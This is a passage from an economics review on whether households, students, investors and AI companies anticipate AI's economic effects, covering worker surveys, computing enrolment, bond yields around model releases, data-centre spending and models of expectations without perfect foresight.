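A household that fully believed the median forecast could still have little reason to prepare. When the model uses the median answers, unemployment among cognitive workers rises from 2.9 percent to 4.6 percent in 2030. That costs the average cognitive worker about 1.7 percent of pay, before any benefits. Cognitive wages are 0.6 percent higher than they would be without AI, which offsets about a third of the loss. A worker who expected this average outcome and wanted to keep spending steady would cut back by only about 1 percent now.

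If a typical family is not saving more because of AI, its behaviour fits its own forecast. The most pessimistic quarter of respondents have a much better reason to save. Their answers imply unemployment of 8 percent or more among cognitive workers, which would nearly triple a worker's risk of being out of work. Comparing their saving with everyone else's would be a fairer test of foresight than looking at the average household.

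### More workers worry about their jobs

Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a Gallup poll in which 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 percentage points from a year earlier. That is a record, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026). Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report on the same poll, says that worry rose among workers with and without college degrees.

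Other surveys give much higher figures. In one by the testing organisation ETS, 58 percent of American workers feared becoming obsolete in the future workforce (Prenori 2026, *Most US Workers Fear Obsolescence In AI Era*). The wording probably explains the difference, since workers may feel safe in their current jobs but doubt they will keep up for decades. The level in any one poll is therefore hard to interpret. Gallup's 7-point rise is more informative because it compares similar answers a year apart.

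Worry about AI is also hard to separate from worry about the current job market. Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, report a Pew Research Center survey in which 48 percent of adults were very concerned that people who want to work cannot find jobs, up from 27 percent in July 2022 and 40 percent by September 2024. Half of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. But the job market could worry people even if they had never heard of AI. Layoffs are historically low, but companies are hiring little, and Americans surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put their chance of finding another job within three months of being laid off at only 46 percent.

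Many people expect AI to bring economic growth without more jobs. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. People who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who thought it would not by 10 percentage points, but those who thought AI would not create more jobs led by 30.4 points. In Maresca's model of the race to own AI, households with a more extreme version of this belief save most of their income. However, a yes-or-no opinion about jobs is much less detailed than a forecast that a family could use to plan its budget.

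### Telling workers that AI could replace 14 or 47 percent of jobs

Surveys like these cannot show whether beliefs about AI change what people do, because worried people differ from calm ones in many other ways. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, addressed this by randomly giving people different estimates of job losses to shift their beliefs. In May and June 2024, they surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan, mostly in office, engineering and creative jobs. They told one group that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14 percent of current jobs, and told another group that the estimate was 47 percent.

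Both numbers came from research that estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, but Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they thought workers would find "exposed" ambiguous. They gave no date and did not name the study.

Before seeing an expert figure, the typical worker expected AI to replace 10 percent of jobs within a year, 20 percent within five years and 30 percent within ten. Even for the ten-year forecast, 59 percent of Japanese and 46 percent of American workers gave the same answer afterwards. On average, workers moved their ten-year forecast about 11 percent of the way towards the expert figure in Japan and about 7 percent in the United States. Seeing a figure of 47 percent instead of 14 therefore raised the average forecast by less than 4 percentage points in Japan and a little over 2 in the United States.

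A sensible forecaster might still respond this way to an unsourced number. People who were confident in their first answer revised it less, at least for some of the forecasts, and everyone revised their answers more for the distant future, where they had less evidence.

The Japanese workers who heard the higher number became more willing to use AI in their jobs. About 75 percent wanted to start, compared with 70 percent of those who heard the lower one. In the United States the share was 63 percent in both groups. About 30 percent of the Americans were already using AI at work, which left few to persuade.

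Neither country's workers became more willing to learn about AI. The American result is limited because most of the Americans said they were already learning about it in some way, so Aoki and colleagues could test only the 532 who were not. The margin of error is wide enough to include a rise of several percentage points. Beliefs had also changed so little that their effect on anything else was hard to measure.

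Those Americans who raised their forecasts became more pessimistic about their own work, expecting it to be in less demand within a year and to require fewer skills. The change was largest among graduates, though the estimates are imprecise. Workers who think their job will soon need less skill have little reason to train for it, so they can foresee the change and still do nothing.

The German experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues did make some workers more willing to train, perhaps because it gave them information about their own occupations, whereas Aoki and colleagues gave a figure for the whole economy. The American and Japanese answers date from mid-2024, and AI has improved so much since then that the same workers might well answer differently now.

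### Knowing what is coming but not what to do

People can hold a firm belief about the future and still not know how to act on it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, tested this with inflation. In most economic models, people who expect prices to rise faster change their spending a good deal, but real households respond much less. Gorodnichenko and Heil suspected that many do not know whether higher inflation means they should buy a car now, pay down the mortgage or move their savings out of the bank.

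In July 2026, they recruited about 4,000 Americans and divided them at random into four groups. One group learned the actual past rate of inflation. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their own finances. A third group got both, and the last got neither. The effect of advice on how people use the news is then

(both − conversation only) − (inflation news only − neither)

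Gorodnichenko and Heil found that advice affected how people turned their beliefs into both planned and actual spending.

People mostly asked the assistant about their own budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back, although higher expected inflation is usually a reason to buy sooner. The conversations also left people about as uncertain as before and did little to improve their understanding of economics. Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that "households may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it."

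Galashin (2023), in *Essays on Economics of Beliefs*, found a similar gap between belief and action in an experiment with 2,872 credit card customers of a large bank. Expert forecasts of inflation and the exchange rate strongly changed the customers' expectations, but their card spending did not change in the way standard models predict.

A household that expects AI to transform the economy has a harder problem than German shoppers had in 2006, when they only had to buy a fridge before VAT rose in January. If the household expects to share in the growth, it should spend more now, but if it expects to lose a job, it should save. If it expects the gains to go to the owners of AI, it should buy shares, and if it expects its occupation to change, it should perhaps retrain.

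Economists have published very little on whether households are saving or spending differently because of AI. Maresca's model implies that low saving would be weak evidence anyway. Job changes are just as hard to interpret. A worker who sees a 46 percent chance of finding new work within three months has good reason to stay in their job, even if they expect their occupation to shrink.

AI could also help people plan better. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write the questions they would ask a chatbot about spending and investing. They gave these questions to two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated what would happen if each person followed the advice for life. Most people would end up closer to what the theory of lifetime saving recommends than they are now. People may not follow the advice, though, since many who struggle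 to save already know that they should.

### Are workers retraining?

In the ETS survey that Prenori describes, 85 percent of American workers said that developing new skills would be necessary, and 71 percent said they were already doing so. The second figure may overstate the response to AI, because workers can count almost anything as developing a skill, from watching a video to earning a degree, and many would have been learning something at work anyway. Three-quarters also said they had no clear indication of what jobs would involve in 2035, so they could hardly be training for them. Workers cited time, cost and a lack of support from employers as obstacles, which suggests that some of those who are not training would like to.

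College enrolment shows no rush to retrain. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), total enrolment in the United States was 0.2 percent higher in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier. Undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent, and only community colleges grew. Adults who retrain often choose these colleges, and Di Giacomo and Lerch found that more people enrolled in them in areas that adopted industrial robots. But community colleges are also cheap, and the EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) attributes the pattern partly to the cost of college, new limits on federal loans for graduate students, and uncertainty about AI in technology subjects. These figures would not include workers who train with their employer or take a short course online.

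Employees who use AI report that they work faster and more creatively, but they were more likely to have good jobs already, according to Jones (2026) in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*. The workers who have gained most from AI so far may therefore be those who needed help least, and learning to use AI may depend more on having an employer who provides it than on foreseeing its effects.

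### Fewer students in computing

Students have changed their plans more visibly than workers or savers. The best available national figures come from DoNews' *美国高校计算机专业选课人数二十年来首次下滑* (2026), a short Chinese news item written by a language model, so they need some caution. It reports that the number of undergraduates majoring in computer and information science at four-year American colleges fell 8.1 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, from 659,700 to 606,100. It also describes research by Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, which found that enrolment in computer science courses at 1,019 colleges fell by an average of 4.6 percent, the first drop in about twenty years.

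An 8 percent fall in the total number of majors implies a much larger fall in new ones. Suppose a department has four classes of 100 students, and each year 100 graduate and 100 normally replace them. If the total drops by 8 percent in a year, from 400 to 368, and no existing students have left early, then only 68 new students have joined, nearly a third fewer than usual.

Individual colleges show the same reversal. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose for nine years in a row, from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, and then fell by 17 percent in a single year. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in the final year and 34 in the year below.

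At Stanford, 70 fewer students graduated in computer science in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14 percent (Bensen 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). This is only one year's change at one university. Students usually settle on a major about two years before they graduate, so many of the 2026 graduates must have chosen theirs around 2024, when Tennessee's numbers were still rising. Stanford is surrounded by technology companies, and its students may have heard sooner that jobs were getting harder to find.

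Younger students may be losing interest in computing too. Nova Learning's *Student Interest Is Shifting From Computer Science & AI Toward Engineering* (2026) reports that 27.9 percent of the secondary students it surveyed in 2026 named computer science or AI as their main interest, down from 42.3 percent in 2025. Interest in software and data science fell by the largest proportion, while interest in cybersecurity held up better. Interest in engineering nearly doubled, to 23 percent. Nova Learning is a small company that surveyed only its own network, 463 students in 2025 and 677 in 2026, so the change could partly reflect who responded.

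### Foresight or a weak job market?

The fall in computing may not reflect foresight about AI. Some students may have left because they expected AI to write software by the time they graduated. But ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) notes that hiring of entry-level software developers has also slowed, so a student who looked only at this year's vacancies would have made the same choice. AI may be one reason for the slow hiring, in which case such students are responding to AI without forecasting anything. Light's research did not establish that AI caused the fall, and DoNews also mentions doubts about the value of a degree and competition from other subjects.

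The timing favours the simpler explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people who looked far ahead could have started avoiding programming soon afterwards, but the number of computing students at Tennessee kept growing for two more years. Students could reasonably have been unsure for that long, since AI might have made programmers more valuable, but many probably waited until older friends struggled to find work.

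Colleges seem to have looked ahead no better. They expanded their computing departments during the boom and now have fewer students to teach. Their building plans fit extrapolative beliefs, though a college would have struggled to justify turning students away in 2021 because of a guess about AI.

If students are following current vacancies, they could repeat the mistake of Muth's farmers, who planted according to last year's price. Many students crowded into computing in 2022 and graduated into a weak market in 2026. If students avoid it in 2026, the class graduating in 2030 will be small, and companies that want more programmers by then will find too few. Radiology escaped this because it had more applicants than training places, so other students filled the places of those whom AI put off. The drop in computing majors suggests that many colleges have no such surplus of applicants.

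Students risk less by acting on a doubtful forecast than experienced programmers do, who would give up a salary to retrain. Young women likewise risked less than experienced operators when telephone exchanges switched to dialling.

In Korinek and colleagues' model, young people keep starting cognitive careers however bad the prospects become. Real students are less passive, but so far they may not have moved far enough to change the model's results. Engineering and business both gained interest in Nova Learning's survey, and both lead mostly to jobs that the model also counts as cognitive. These students are avoiding an occupation where graduates already struggle to find work. If they believed that AI would soon do most office work, more of them would be training as electricians or nurses.

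## How investors and AI companies are responding to expected AI

Investors and AI companies should have better foresight than households or students, because forecasting is much of their work and they lose money when they get it wrong. Economists have used bond prices and company spending to infer what these groups expect from AI, but judging whether those expectations are accurate is much harder.

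### Bond yields around AI releases

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until the borrower repays it. When more investors want a bond, its price rises and its yield falls. A bond that will pay $100 in thirty years costs about $30.80 at a yield of 4 percent and $31.70 at 3.9 percent, so a fall of a tenth of a percentage point in the yield raises the price by about 3 percent.

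*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields before and after 30 dates when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Elon Musk's xAI released a major AI model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to a release in December 2025. It follows yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after. It starts before the release because companies sometimes let outside experts try a model before the public could.

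Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so many of these windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi assumed that the effects of different releases add up. If a day came 3 days after one release and 10 days before another, they treated that day's change in yields as

(effect 3 days after a release) + (effect 10 days before a release) + other news

They then estimated the effects that best fitted the whole period and added them up to get the total change around a typical release.

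Yields on bonds of some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average. The fall started 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower about six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, also fell, so investors were not simply expecting lower inflation.

To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, they found that chance would produce a change as large as the real one about 4 percent of the time for the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, and 13 percent of the time for the longer period.

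The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17, and the probabilities of falls this large arising by chance were 0.7 and 4 percent. Leaving out any single date made little difference, even 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Without certain pairs or trios of dates, yields still fell, but by an amount that chance could explain.

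Yields did not rise around the 13 releases that seemed to be bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest these releases were weaker good news, since forecasters on average became slightly more confident of human-level AI by 2040 around them too.

Repeated falls in bond yields around AI releases are hard to reconcile with rational expectations, under which the surprises from many releases should roughly cancel. If yields reliably fell around releases, anyone could profit by buying bonds three weeks before each one. Björkegren (2026) points out in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that the falls make sense if AI kept surprising investors in the same direction. Three years may be too short for such surprises to even out.

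### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

The formula that links interest rates to growth implies that investors who expect to be richer should lend less, which should raise yields. Yields fell instead, and economists have offered several explanations.

The gloomiest explanation, raised in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, is that investors doubt AI will make most people richer. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if this is right, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to 1.47 points, most of a normal growth rate of 2 percent. Investors who had become that pessimistic would hardly have kept paying such high prices for shares.

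Interest rates might instead have fallen because investors came to see extinction, or an abundance that would make savings pointless, as less likely, since both prospects raise rates. But the perceived annual chance of such an outcome would have had to drop by about 2.9 percentage points over the 30 releases, so investors would have had to put it at nearly 3 percent or more in 2022, which few can have done. A change in the risk of extinction also should not affect the price of ordinary bonds relative to inflation-protected ones, because extinction would make both worthless, yet long-term ordinary bonds became relatively more expensive.

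Fear of losing work to AI may also lead households to put more savings into safe assets. According to Marginal Revolution, this happens in Maresca's later model, where yields fall on loans of every length even when AI spreads quickly. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, published by the bond specialist PIMCO, favours this explanation.

Another explanation is that rich people save more of their income than others do, so if AI makes shareholders richer, they will save more and put some of it into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this argument to the economist Ricardo Caballero. It is more hopeful than the others, because everyone's spending could still be rising.

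Bondholders might also see AI as good news for the government's finances. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron explain that tax revenue rises with the economy while much government spending does not. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make the government's existing debt worth $1.3 trillion more, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully allowed for this.

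They found that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around 17 releases. In proportion, an average release would need to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 points a year to produce that fall. This change in expectations is far smaller than the gloomy explanation requires, and in the opposite direction. But investors would also have to trust Congress not to use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

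### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If AI made government debt safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in its price. This is only a partial test, because The Two Cents expects most of the gain to come from lower inflation and from investors demanding less extra return for holding long-term bonds.

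Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, remove both of these influences. They estimate the inflation-adjusted short-term interest rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. This expected rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points across three-day windows around AI news, depending on which of four models they used. Investors therefore seem to have lowered their interest rate forecasts. A safer government does not explain this change well.

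The argument about rich savers works only if good news makes shareholders richer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. Much of the gain may have gone to the owners of private AI companies, whose wealth neither measure includes.

How yields respond to a new model may depend on who controls it. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and compared 23 open releases with 24 closed ones. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so their combined effect was roughly zero. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved similarly around both kinds.

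If investors cared only about how fast AI was improving, yields should have moved in the same direction around closed and open model releases. The difference makes more sense if investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains and open ones to spread them, which would favour the explanations based on job losses and rich savers. But in some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Open models also tend to be less capable, which could explain some of the difference. Björkegren found no clear difference in yields between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, the comparison in which Andrews and Farboodi found their strongest result.

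Better evidence would come from asking investors, before and after a release, what growth they expect and how safe they think their own income is. Data on who buys the bonds would also help. If workers in exposed occupations were buying, fear of job loss would be the more likely explanation. If the buyers were mostly rich shareholders, Caballero's argument would look stronger.

The overall level of yields is an even less reliable guide to beliefs about AI. Long-term yields were at multiyear highs in September 2026, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). By Chow and colleagues' argument, this might mean that investors had started to expect a boom, but it could also reflect AI companies' heavy borrowing to build data centres, since lenders want higher yields when there are more bonds to buy. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing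 Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, see signs of this pressure in the gap between yields on long-term bonds and related interest rates. MSCI thinks the pressure has limits, because investors increasingly treat AI companies' bonds as riskier than the government's. Christensen and Rudebusch estimate that expected long-run interest rates have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, although AI news pushed them down.

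### Share prices

Stock market investors seem to distinguish important AI releases from minor ones. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies whose share prices usually move with AI news to companies whose prices do not. Over the three days around 29 releases by leading developers, shares in the first group gained about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in the second. For 36 releases by other developers, the difference was only 0.3 points.

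Investors can still be slow to react to public information. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but the shock to American markets came a week later, on 27 January. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) attributes the large falls in the shares of chip and data-centre companies to R1's low reported costs, which made investors doubt how much computing power AI would need. When another strong Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 at prices close to those of its leading rivals, the reaction was concentrated among competing Chinese developers. Investors seem to have understood the difference between the two releases.

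Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that people buy AI shares partly as insurance, so high prices do not necessarily mean that investors expect high profits. A worker who expects AI to threaten their wage may accept a poor average return on AI shares because the shares will do best if the job disappears. Most people cannot buy stakes in private AI companies, so this demand pushes up the price of publicly traded AI shares.

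### What AI companies are spending

The largest investments in AI come from the companies that build its data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, which is still less than 4 percent of what the planner in Epoch AI's model would spend.

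In January, Amazon, Google and Meta underestimated how much they would spend in 2026, and by October they had raised their forecasts by about 11 percent in total. That month, the research company TrendForce also raised its forecast for nine American and Chinese companies' spending growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent, which would take their total spending above $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

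### Working back from spending to beliefs

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume that AI spending is rational and calculate how large a boom would justify it. They do this for five companies' total investment and for each company separately.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
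| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 | 2.0 times |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 | 3.6 times |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 | 2.5 times |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 | 6.1 times |
| All five | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 | 2.7 times |

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies were not expanding in 2022, so the $155 billion they spent only replaced old equipment. They also assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. On these assumptions, the companies owned equipment worth $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion.

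They next assume that companies keep building until one more data centre would only just cover its costs, including the return investors require. In their model, the amount of equipment companies want then rises in proportion to their productivity.

Now suppose productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of m. In the first year, the companies replace a quarter of their old equipment and expand the total from 620 to 620m. In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger total. Their spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 is therefore

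620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m]

The figures in the table add up to $2,452 billion for those four years, which gives an m of about 2.7. Equipment would grow to about $1,670 billion. That would take about $1,050 billion of expansion, plus replacements of $155 billion in the first year and $1,250 billion over the next three.

The AI sector produced only about 3 percent of output before the boom, so a 2.7-fold rise in its productivity adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then consider two more possible booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. GDP is about 20 percent higher if one happens and 58 percent higher if both do.

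Company spending from 2024 to 2027 has no bearing on those later odds. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents maximum uncertainty. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, therefore treats the 5 percent figure as the most useful for decisions and the higher ones as unlikely extremes.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The spending figures are partly guesses, because none of the five companies had published a formal forecast for 2027, and Wachter and Wachter's estimate for that year makes up 44 percent of the total. The same calculation using only spending from 2024 to 2026 gives a rise of about 2.0 times instead of 2.7.

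The result also depends on how quickly companies can build. The calculation puts the whole expansion in the first year, but real spending started slowly and accelerated because companies had to wait for chips, buildings and power. If they had replaced only $155 billion of equipment a year until the end of 2027 and then added all the new equipment at once, the same spending would imply a rise of almost 4 times. The true timing lies between these two cases.

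The estimated size of the boom also depends on how likely companies thought another one was. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies were responding to a boom that had already happened and expected no others until 2028. But a company that thinks another boom is likely will build early, because data centres take time to build. If companies had seen an even chance of a second boom of the same size, the model's formula would give a size of about 1.9 times for the first.

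A given amount of spending can imply a larger or smaller boom, depending on market power. A company with little competition builds less to keep prices high, so the same spending implies a larger boom. If companies expect one of them to win the whole market, each may build enough to serve most of it. They then build more in total than the market can use, and the calculation overstates the boom. Wachter and Wachter partly allow for this by doing the calculation separately for each company, as if it expected to be the sole survivor. On that calculation, even Amazon's productivity would have to double, although much of its 2022 spending was on warehouses.

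### Why this cannot test foresight

Wachter and Wachter say they are measuring the boom that managers believe in, which may never arrive. Their method would produce an estimate of some boom whatever companies spent. If the five companies had spent twice as much, the formula would have given a rise of almost 5 times, so excessive building would look like great confidence. The results cannot show that companies have rational expectations, because the calculation assumes that they do.

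Research on bond yields has a similar weakness, because the explanations for falling yields let an economist attribute any change in yields to some rational belief. Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, which could be true whether or not investors' forecasts are accurate.

Bond investors and AI companies may also disagree about future growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the expected boom raises safe interest rates by about half a percentage point in the long run, whereas in practice good news about AI has lowered yields. If yields fell because bond investors doubt that growth will rise, they and the AI companies cannot both be right. But fear of job losses or saving by the rich could also lower yields, even if investors expect growth.

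To test foresight, economists need to compare outcomes with forecasts that people stated independently of their investments. Executives' public statements are one source of such forecasts, but they are unreliable. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described a future with millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate. Wachter and Wachter estimate that such AI would add $52 trillion a year to output, about 22 times what the AI sector in their model would produce in 2027. Companies are investing far less than that future would justify, so they either do not expect it or cannot build fast enough.

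The Metaculus forecast of when general AI will arrive is a more precise measure of expectations than AI companies' investment, and the forecasters have no spending on data centres to justify. Over four years, the median forecast moved from about 2060 to 2028. Rational forecasters can make one large revision when something unexpected happens, but a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they were reacting too slowly to each piece of news.

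### The railway boom

Past investment booms offer another test because their outcomes are known. Wachter and Wachter consider the American railways the closest parallel to AI. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. GDP per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910. Only about 93,000 miles remained by 2020, but most of the track closed decades after the boom, when cars and motorways took its traffic.

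These figures are good evidence that the railways were worth building, although other inventions also contributed to growth. They are much weaker evidence that railway investors forecast well. Many American railway companies went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1893, while the network was still expanding. The country could benefit greatly from the track even when its investors lost their money. A proper test would compare the traffic and profits that investors expected with what they got.

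The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s went worse because companies laid far more optical fibre than customers would soon need. Investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP, compared with 1.2 percent for the five AI companies in 2025 and a forecast 2.4 percent in 2026.

Railway companies could wait decades for traffic to catch up with their track, but the equipment AI companies buy has a useful life of only about four years. If AI companies have overestimated demand for the data centres they are equipping in 2026, they will find out by about 2030.

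## What happens to the models when people do not foresee

Forecasters and AI companies have repeatedly had to revise their expectations, yet households in many models of an AI transition know wages and interest rates decades ahead. Moll argues that real households could not make such forecasts, because they would first have to predict how much wealth everyone else will have.

### Why a wage forecast needs everyone's wealth

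Suppose ten families own 500 of capital between them. If each owns 50, and families with so little save nothing, the economy will still have 500 next year. If two families own 200 each and the other eight own 12.5 each, and the rich families add 5 percent to their wealth every year, it will have 520. Wages and interest rates depend mainly on total capital, so they are about the same in both economies today but will differ next year. To forecast them, a person has to know who owns the capital and how much each kind of family saves.

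An economist may describe the distribution of wealth in such a model as a list of 100,000 numbers, each giving the share of people with a particular income and wealth. People with rational expectations forecast how the whole list will change, including how everyone else will react, although they care only about their own pay and the interest on their savings. Mathematicians nicknamed the resulting equation the "Monster equation", and it is hard to solve even with the best computing methods. In Moll's example, a person who wants to forecast interest rates before taking out a mortgage would have to forecast the wealth of every household in the country or even the world.

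AI makes the forecast even harder because it may change who owns wealth. Modellers usually avoid the Monster equation by assuming a single typical household or by treating AI's arrival as a surprise shock. Both shortcuts make the models much easier to solve, but the second assumes people have perfect foresight after the shock.

Moll sets three criteria for a replacement but does not settle on one. It should make people's decisions simpler to calculate. It should fit the survey evidence, including the fact that people disagree. And it should let beliefs respond to events in the model, including changes in policy, so that economists do not repeat the mistake Lucas identified. Moll also wants forecasts to be roughly right in stable, familiar conditions, but accepts larger errors in unfamiliar ones, such as a pandemic.

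Defenders of rational expectations reply that every alternative once again lets the modeller choose what people believe. As Sargent pointed out, people can be wrong in infinitely many ways, but there is "only one way to be correct".

### Four ways to forecast without foresight

Moll proposes models in which people forecast prices directly. The economist gives them a forecasting rule, works out what they would buy, sell and save, and finds the prices at which markets balance this year. People then update their forecasts, and the economist repeats the process for the next year. Korinek and colleagues' month-by-month model of the US economy works in a broadly similar way.

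The simplest rule is to learn from past data:

new forecast = old forecast + g × (what happened − old forecast)

The weight a person gives to the latest year is g. If all past years count equally, g shrinks as experience grows. A worker who has seen wages rise by 1 percent a year for 40 years, and then fall by 4 percent a year for 5 years, still expects a rise of 0.4 percent. A worker who always gives the latest year a weight of 0.2 expects a fall of 2.4 percent. Learning from past data works well when the future resembles the past, but after a long calm period, people who count all years equally are slow to notice a change.

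People with extrapolative beliefs project the latest change forward. If their pay rose from 100 last year to 103 this year, they expect about 106 next year. They forecast well while a trend lasts and badly when it turns. Unlike learners, they can keep making this mistake even after seeing many trends turn.

In level-k reasoning, people understand the news but think only a few steps ahead about how others will react. In the earlier example of Muth's farmers, a blight raises the crop's price by 3 if nobody plants extra, and every extra unit planted lowers the price by half a unit. Farmers who think one step ahead assume nobody else will react. They expect a rise of 3 and plant 3 extra, so the price rises by only 1.5. Farmers who think two steps ahead expect that rise of 1.5 and plant 1.5 extra, so the price rises by 2.25. With more steps, the rise approaches 2, the rational expectations answer.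 A student who expects AI to take over office work might likewise train as an electrician because electricians earn well today, without considering how many others will do the same.

Xavier Gabaix proposed cognitive discounting, the last of these rules, in a 2020 paper. People start from what they regard as normal and adjust only part of the way towards the rational forecast. The adjustment shrinks with distance:

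forecast = normal level + mᵏ × (rational forecast − normal level)

Here k is the number of quarters until the event and m is a number between 0 and 1. Gabaix used 0.85 for m, so news of an event one quarter away counts for 85 percent, a year away for 52 percent, and five years away for about 4 percent.

### A pay cut five years away

The household in the earlier example earns 100 a year for 5 years and then 60 a year for 15, and with perfect foresight it saves 30 a year at first. If it instead discounts the news of the pay cut by 15 percent for every quarter until the cut begins, it initially expects later pay of 100 − 0.039 × 40, or about 98.4. It therefore thinks it can spend 98.8 a year and saves about 1.

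The household makes a new plan each year, and the news counts for more as the date approaches.

| Year | Time until the pay cut | Weight on the news | Spending | Saving | Saving with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 4% | 98.8 | 1.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 years | 7% | 97.7 | 2.3 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 years | 14% | 95.5 | 4.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 2 years | 27% | 90.9 | 9.1 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 year | 52% | 81.5 | 18.5 | 30 |

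The household has saved 36 by the time its pay falls, compared with 150 under perfect foresight. Its spending drops by 23 percent that year, from 81.5 to 62.4. Even this much saving depends on treating the whole pay cut as one piece of news arriving at the start of year 6. If the household discounted each later year separately, giving year 20 far less weight than year 6, it would save only about 0.2 in the first year.

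This example also supports the defenders of rational expectations, because a modeller could get almost any amount of early saving by choosing m. If m is 0.95 instead of 0.85, news five years ahead counts for 36 percent and the household saves about 11 in the first year. Surveys can narrow the range for m, but most ask about the next year or so, while the news that matters most in an AI transition may be five or ten years away.

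Cognitive discounting also explains some observed behaviour poorly. With m at 0.85, news about an event one month ahead gets about 95 percent of its full weight. Unemployed workers would therefore cut their spending well before their benefits ran out, but in the bank records their spending dropped when the benefits stopped. Present bias explains that drop better. Cognitive discounting matters most for distant news. A planner in Epoch AI's GATE model who discounted this way would give full automation ten years ahead a weight of only 0.15 percent.

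Moll also objects that cognitive discounting, in its standard form, fails the test of simplicity. It shrinks the rational forecast, so someone must first solve the Monster equation. A modeller could shrink a cruder forecast instead, but would then have to choose that forecast too.

### Inflation before or after the productivity gains

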